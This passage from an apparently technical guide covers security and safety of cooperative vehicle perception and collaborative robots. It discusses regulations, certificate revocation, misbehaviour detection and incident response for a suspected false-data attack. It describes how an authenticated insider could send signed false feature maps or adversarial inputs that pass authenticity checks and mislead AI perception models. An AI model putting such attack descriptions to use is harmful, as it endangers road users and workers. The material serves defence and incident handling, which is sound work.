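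Binding federal rules mostly concern where equipment comes from. A Commerce Department rule bans new cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software has certain links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027, so it affects cars that went on sale in 2026. The Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising most new models of foreign-made drones in December 2025. The Commerce Department also opened a national-security investigation into imported robots and industrial machinery in September 2025. Such investigations can lead to tariffs or import limits, so a US buyer should check for any before ordering a foreign robot arm. These measures may keep out a hostile supplier, but they don't involve testing whether a robot resists an adversarial patch, and they don't address owners who alter domestic cars.

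### Where safety and security conflict

A security update can invalidate a safety approval, because engineers approve a machine with a particular version of its software. Suppose an update encrypts the link between the cell's scanner and its controller, and adds 0.06 seconds to the reaction time. If the worker and the arm approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, the required protective distance grows by about 0.16 metres. If the cell had no distance to spare, the update makes it unsafe even though it fixes a security flaw.

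The Machinery Regulation's test for a "substantial modification" is narrower than the engineering one. A digital change qualifies only if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A manufacturer can plan for routine updates by stating in the original risk assessment how much delay an update may add, then measuring the delay from each update before release. An operator who retrains the hand detector without consulting the manufacturer can't rely on such a plan.

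Waiting for approval leaves the vulnerability open, sometimes for weeks. Until then, the operator can disconnect the arm from the network or run it more slowly. Disconnecting it must also be safe, and the Regulation requires that a machine that loses its connection can still stop and does not drop what it is holding.

Access control causes a different conflict, because security engineers normally want a login before any command, but the emergency stop must be quickly accessible and work at all times, in every operating mode. A worker with a trapped hand can't type a password, so the CELL's designer should require a login for restarting the arm and changing its safety settings, but accept that anyone at the bench can stop it. This fits the Regulation, under which releasing the emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one.

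Gleirscher and colleagues describe a way to handle such conflicts in which safety and security engineers work separately but meet at agreed points to exchange information and settle trade-offs. For the CELL, they should meet before every update so that the security engineer can list any changes to timing, access and settings, and the safety engineer can decide what to test again. Gleirscher and colleagues also mention a technical report, IEC TR 63069, which advocates carrying out the safety analysis inside a security perimeter. A perimeter suits a factory network better than the JUNCTION, where the false data come from a partner already inside it.

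### Which rules reach signed false data

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to covering attacks by an authenticated insider. It requires makers to ensure that no remote device communicating with a machine leads to a hazardous situation, with no exception for authorised devices. A warehouse robot that hits a worker because a partner sent it false data would seem to breach this requirement. The rule doesn't apply to the cars at the junction, because the Regulation excludes cars.

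Article 15 covers "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and a false feature map fits that description well. A false box in late fusion may fall outside it if an ordinary program merges the boxes, because no AI model makes a mistake. The Cyber Resilience Act will require products to protect data against changes that the user hasn't authorised, but a car owner who falsifies data on their own equipment has authorised the change.

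UN Regulation 155 lists malicious messages between vehicles as a threat, and its listed countermeasure is to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. A malicious message from an insider passes both checks. The manufacturer must also assess risks beyond the list, so a thorough assessment would include insiders. However, an assessor who only works through the list would approve a car that accepts any correctly signed message as true.

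Standards for reporting misbehaviour address this gap more directly. ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 103 759 in 2023. It defines how a vehicle reports suspicious messages to a misbehaviour authority, which collects reports and investigates the senders. The vehicle attaches the messages as evidence. Because each carries its sender's signature, the reporting vehicle can't have invented them, although it could still lie about what its own sensors detected. The first edition defined checks for messages in which a car describes itself or warns of an event. Feature maps have no comparable standard checks, so the JUNCTION's operator would have to define them.

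### Revoking a car's credentials

Cars carry many short-lived certificates and switch between them, because anyone with a radio could follow a car around the city if it used one permanent certificate. In the US design, a car has at least 20 valid certificates each week and can store three years' supply, or about 3,100. If each car had a single permanent certificate, an authority could publish its number and every receiver would reject it.

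To avoid listing all of these, the US system derives identifying values in the certificates from a secret seed that changes weekly:

$$s_{i+1}=H(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the seed for week $i$, and $H$ is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. To revoke a car in week 40, the authority publishes $s_{40}$. Receivers can then compute $s_{41}$, $s_{42}$ and so on, and recognise all the car's later certificates. They can't compute $s_{39}$, so they can't trace its earlier journeys. The actual design combines two such chains, held by separate organisations, so that neither organisation can track a car alone.

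Revocation works only once the revocation list reaches the receivers. In the European system, the authorities mainly stop issuing new certificates to a dishonest car, but it can keep using those it has already downloaded, which may be up to three months' supply. This does not protect the next car to arrive at the junction. The cars there have to ignore the dishonest car on their own, and keep tracking it by position in case it reappears under another certificate. Since one car can hold several valid certificates, the misbehaviour authority should check how many different cars sent the accusations, not just how many certificates were used.

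Wrongly excluding an honest partner does more harm the longer it lasts and the more cars it affects. If the ego vehicle ignores the partner for one crossing, it misses whatever only that partner could see. If the authority revokes the partner's credentials, every car the partner meets goes without its warnings until the owner gets new credentials, perhaps after a visit to a garage. Wrongly excluding the roadside unit deprives every passing car of its data. An attacker could try to cause such an exclusion by making an honest partner look dishonest.

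Current detection isn't good enough for automatic revocation. The US Department of Transportation's *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System* (2026) summarises a study that used 278 pairs of vehicle trajectories from Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which roadside anomaly detection was 92.86% accurate online in scenarios with attacks on vehicle messages. That figure counts both missed attacks and false alarms as errors, so it doesn't show how many cars sending genuine messages the system would wrongly flag. A 7.14% false-alarm rate would mean wrongly flagging about 71 of every thousand such cars.

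Requiring three junctions to flag the same car would reduce this to about one in 2,700 if their errors were independent. Often they won't be, because a misaligned lidar can cause the same error at every junction the car passes. A car with this fault should get a repair notice, and other cars should ignore its data until it is repaired, but it would be wrong to revoke its credentials as if it were deliberately sending false data.

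### A suspected attack at the JUNCTION

Suppose the merged perception data shows a neighbouring car drifting half a metre towards the ego vehicle's lane, but the ego vehicle's own lidar shows that car driving straight. Nobody yet knows whether the partner that supplied the false position is hostile or faulty.

#### Reach a safe state, then isolate

The ego vehicle should follow the operator's fallback rules before diagnosing the fault. It then removes the suspected partner's data from fusion. If the false position remains, the fault may lie in the shared perception model, so the vehicle stops using the merged result and relies on its separate detector. If several cars report similar errors from the roadside unit, the operator isolates that unit too. Recording should continue during isolation, since a restart can erase the only trace of an intruder.

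#### Preserve the evidence

The cars and the roadside unit should keep a rolling record of the last 30 seconds of data and save it when a serious disagreement occurs. At the message sizes measured in Sydney, three partners sending uncompressed feature maps ten times a second would produce between 4 and 17 gigabytes in that time. Sending finished boxes instead would produce about 0.1 gigabytes.

Investigators need the original signed messages. If the vehicle saves only the merged result, or decodes the messages and stores them in another format, nobody can later verify who sent what. They also need the raw sensor data, the clock settings and the versions of the software and model.

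Where the Machinery Regulation applies, it requires a five-year log of interventions and versions of safety software. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, makers must also enable data on safety decisions to be recorded and kept for one year. Neither rule clearly requires anyone to keep the camera images or partner messages that would reveal an adversarial input, so complying with them is not a substitute for keeping that data.

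#### Tell an attack from a fault

The investigators should compare the suspected partner's errors on every object, including those that didn't affect the ego vehicle. Common faults leave recognisable patterns.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every object is displaced, and distant ones more than near ones | Turned lidar or wrong heading |
| Moving objects are displaced along their direction of travel, but parked ones are correct | Wrong clock or delayed message |
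| One car is displaced towards the victim's lane, and its neighbours are correct | Attack, or a detector error on that car |
| The features sent don't match those recomputed from the partner's raw data | Altered software or a processing fault |

A wrong clock can't make a car that is driving straight appear to drift sideways, so investigators can quickly rule it out in this case. Recomputing the features is the best test of whether somebody changed them after the measurement, but it requires the partner's raw recording, which a dishonest owner might withhold or falsify. An attacker could also make the attack look accidental by shifting everything, as a turned lidar does.

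#### Notify

The investigation may take weeks, and some deadlines are much shorter.

| Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | Misbehaviour authority | When it next has a connection |
| Maker of the roadside unit, if somebody exploited a flaw in it | National incident response team and ENISA | Within 24 and 72 hours, then a final report |
| The JUNCTION's operator, if the EU's NIS2 Directive covers it and the incident is significant | National authority or incident response team | Within 24 and 72 hours, then a final report, normally within a month |
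| Maker of the compromised car | Vehicle approval authority | At least once a year, or more often if relevant |

UN Regulation 155 sets no 24-hour deadline for the car's maker, even though the compromised car sent the false data. The operator should therefore contact the maker directly, since other cars with the same software may have the same flaw. An early notification should describe what happened and call it an attack only once the evidence supports that.

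#### Correct, re-test and return

The correction depends on the cause. A lidar that has been turned out of position needs realigning, while a hijacked car needs its software repaired and new cryptographic keys, because the intruder may have copied the old ones. If the error came from the shared model, every car that uses it needs an update.

Testers should first replay the recorded messages to confirm that the correction works. They should then run adaptive attacks on the corrected system, count its false alarms in ordinary traffic and measure its reaction time again.

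The partner can return in stages. At first, the other cars record its data without using them. If the data match what the cars' own sensors detect over a period the operator has set in advance, the cars start using its warnings about hidden objects again. A corrected roadside unit should go through the same stages while traffic is light, before rush hour, because an error in its update would affect every car that passes.
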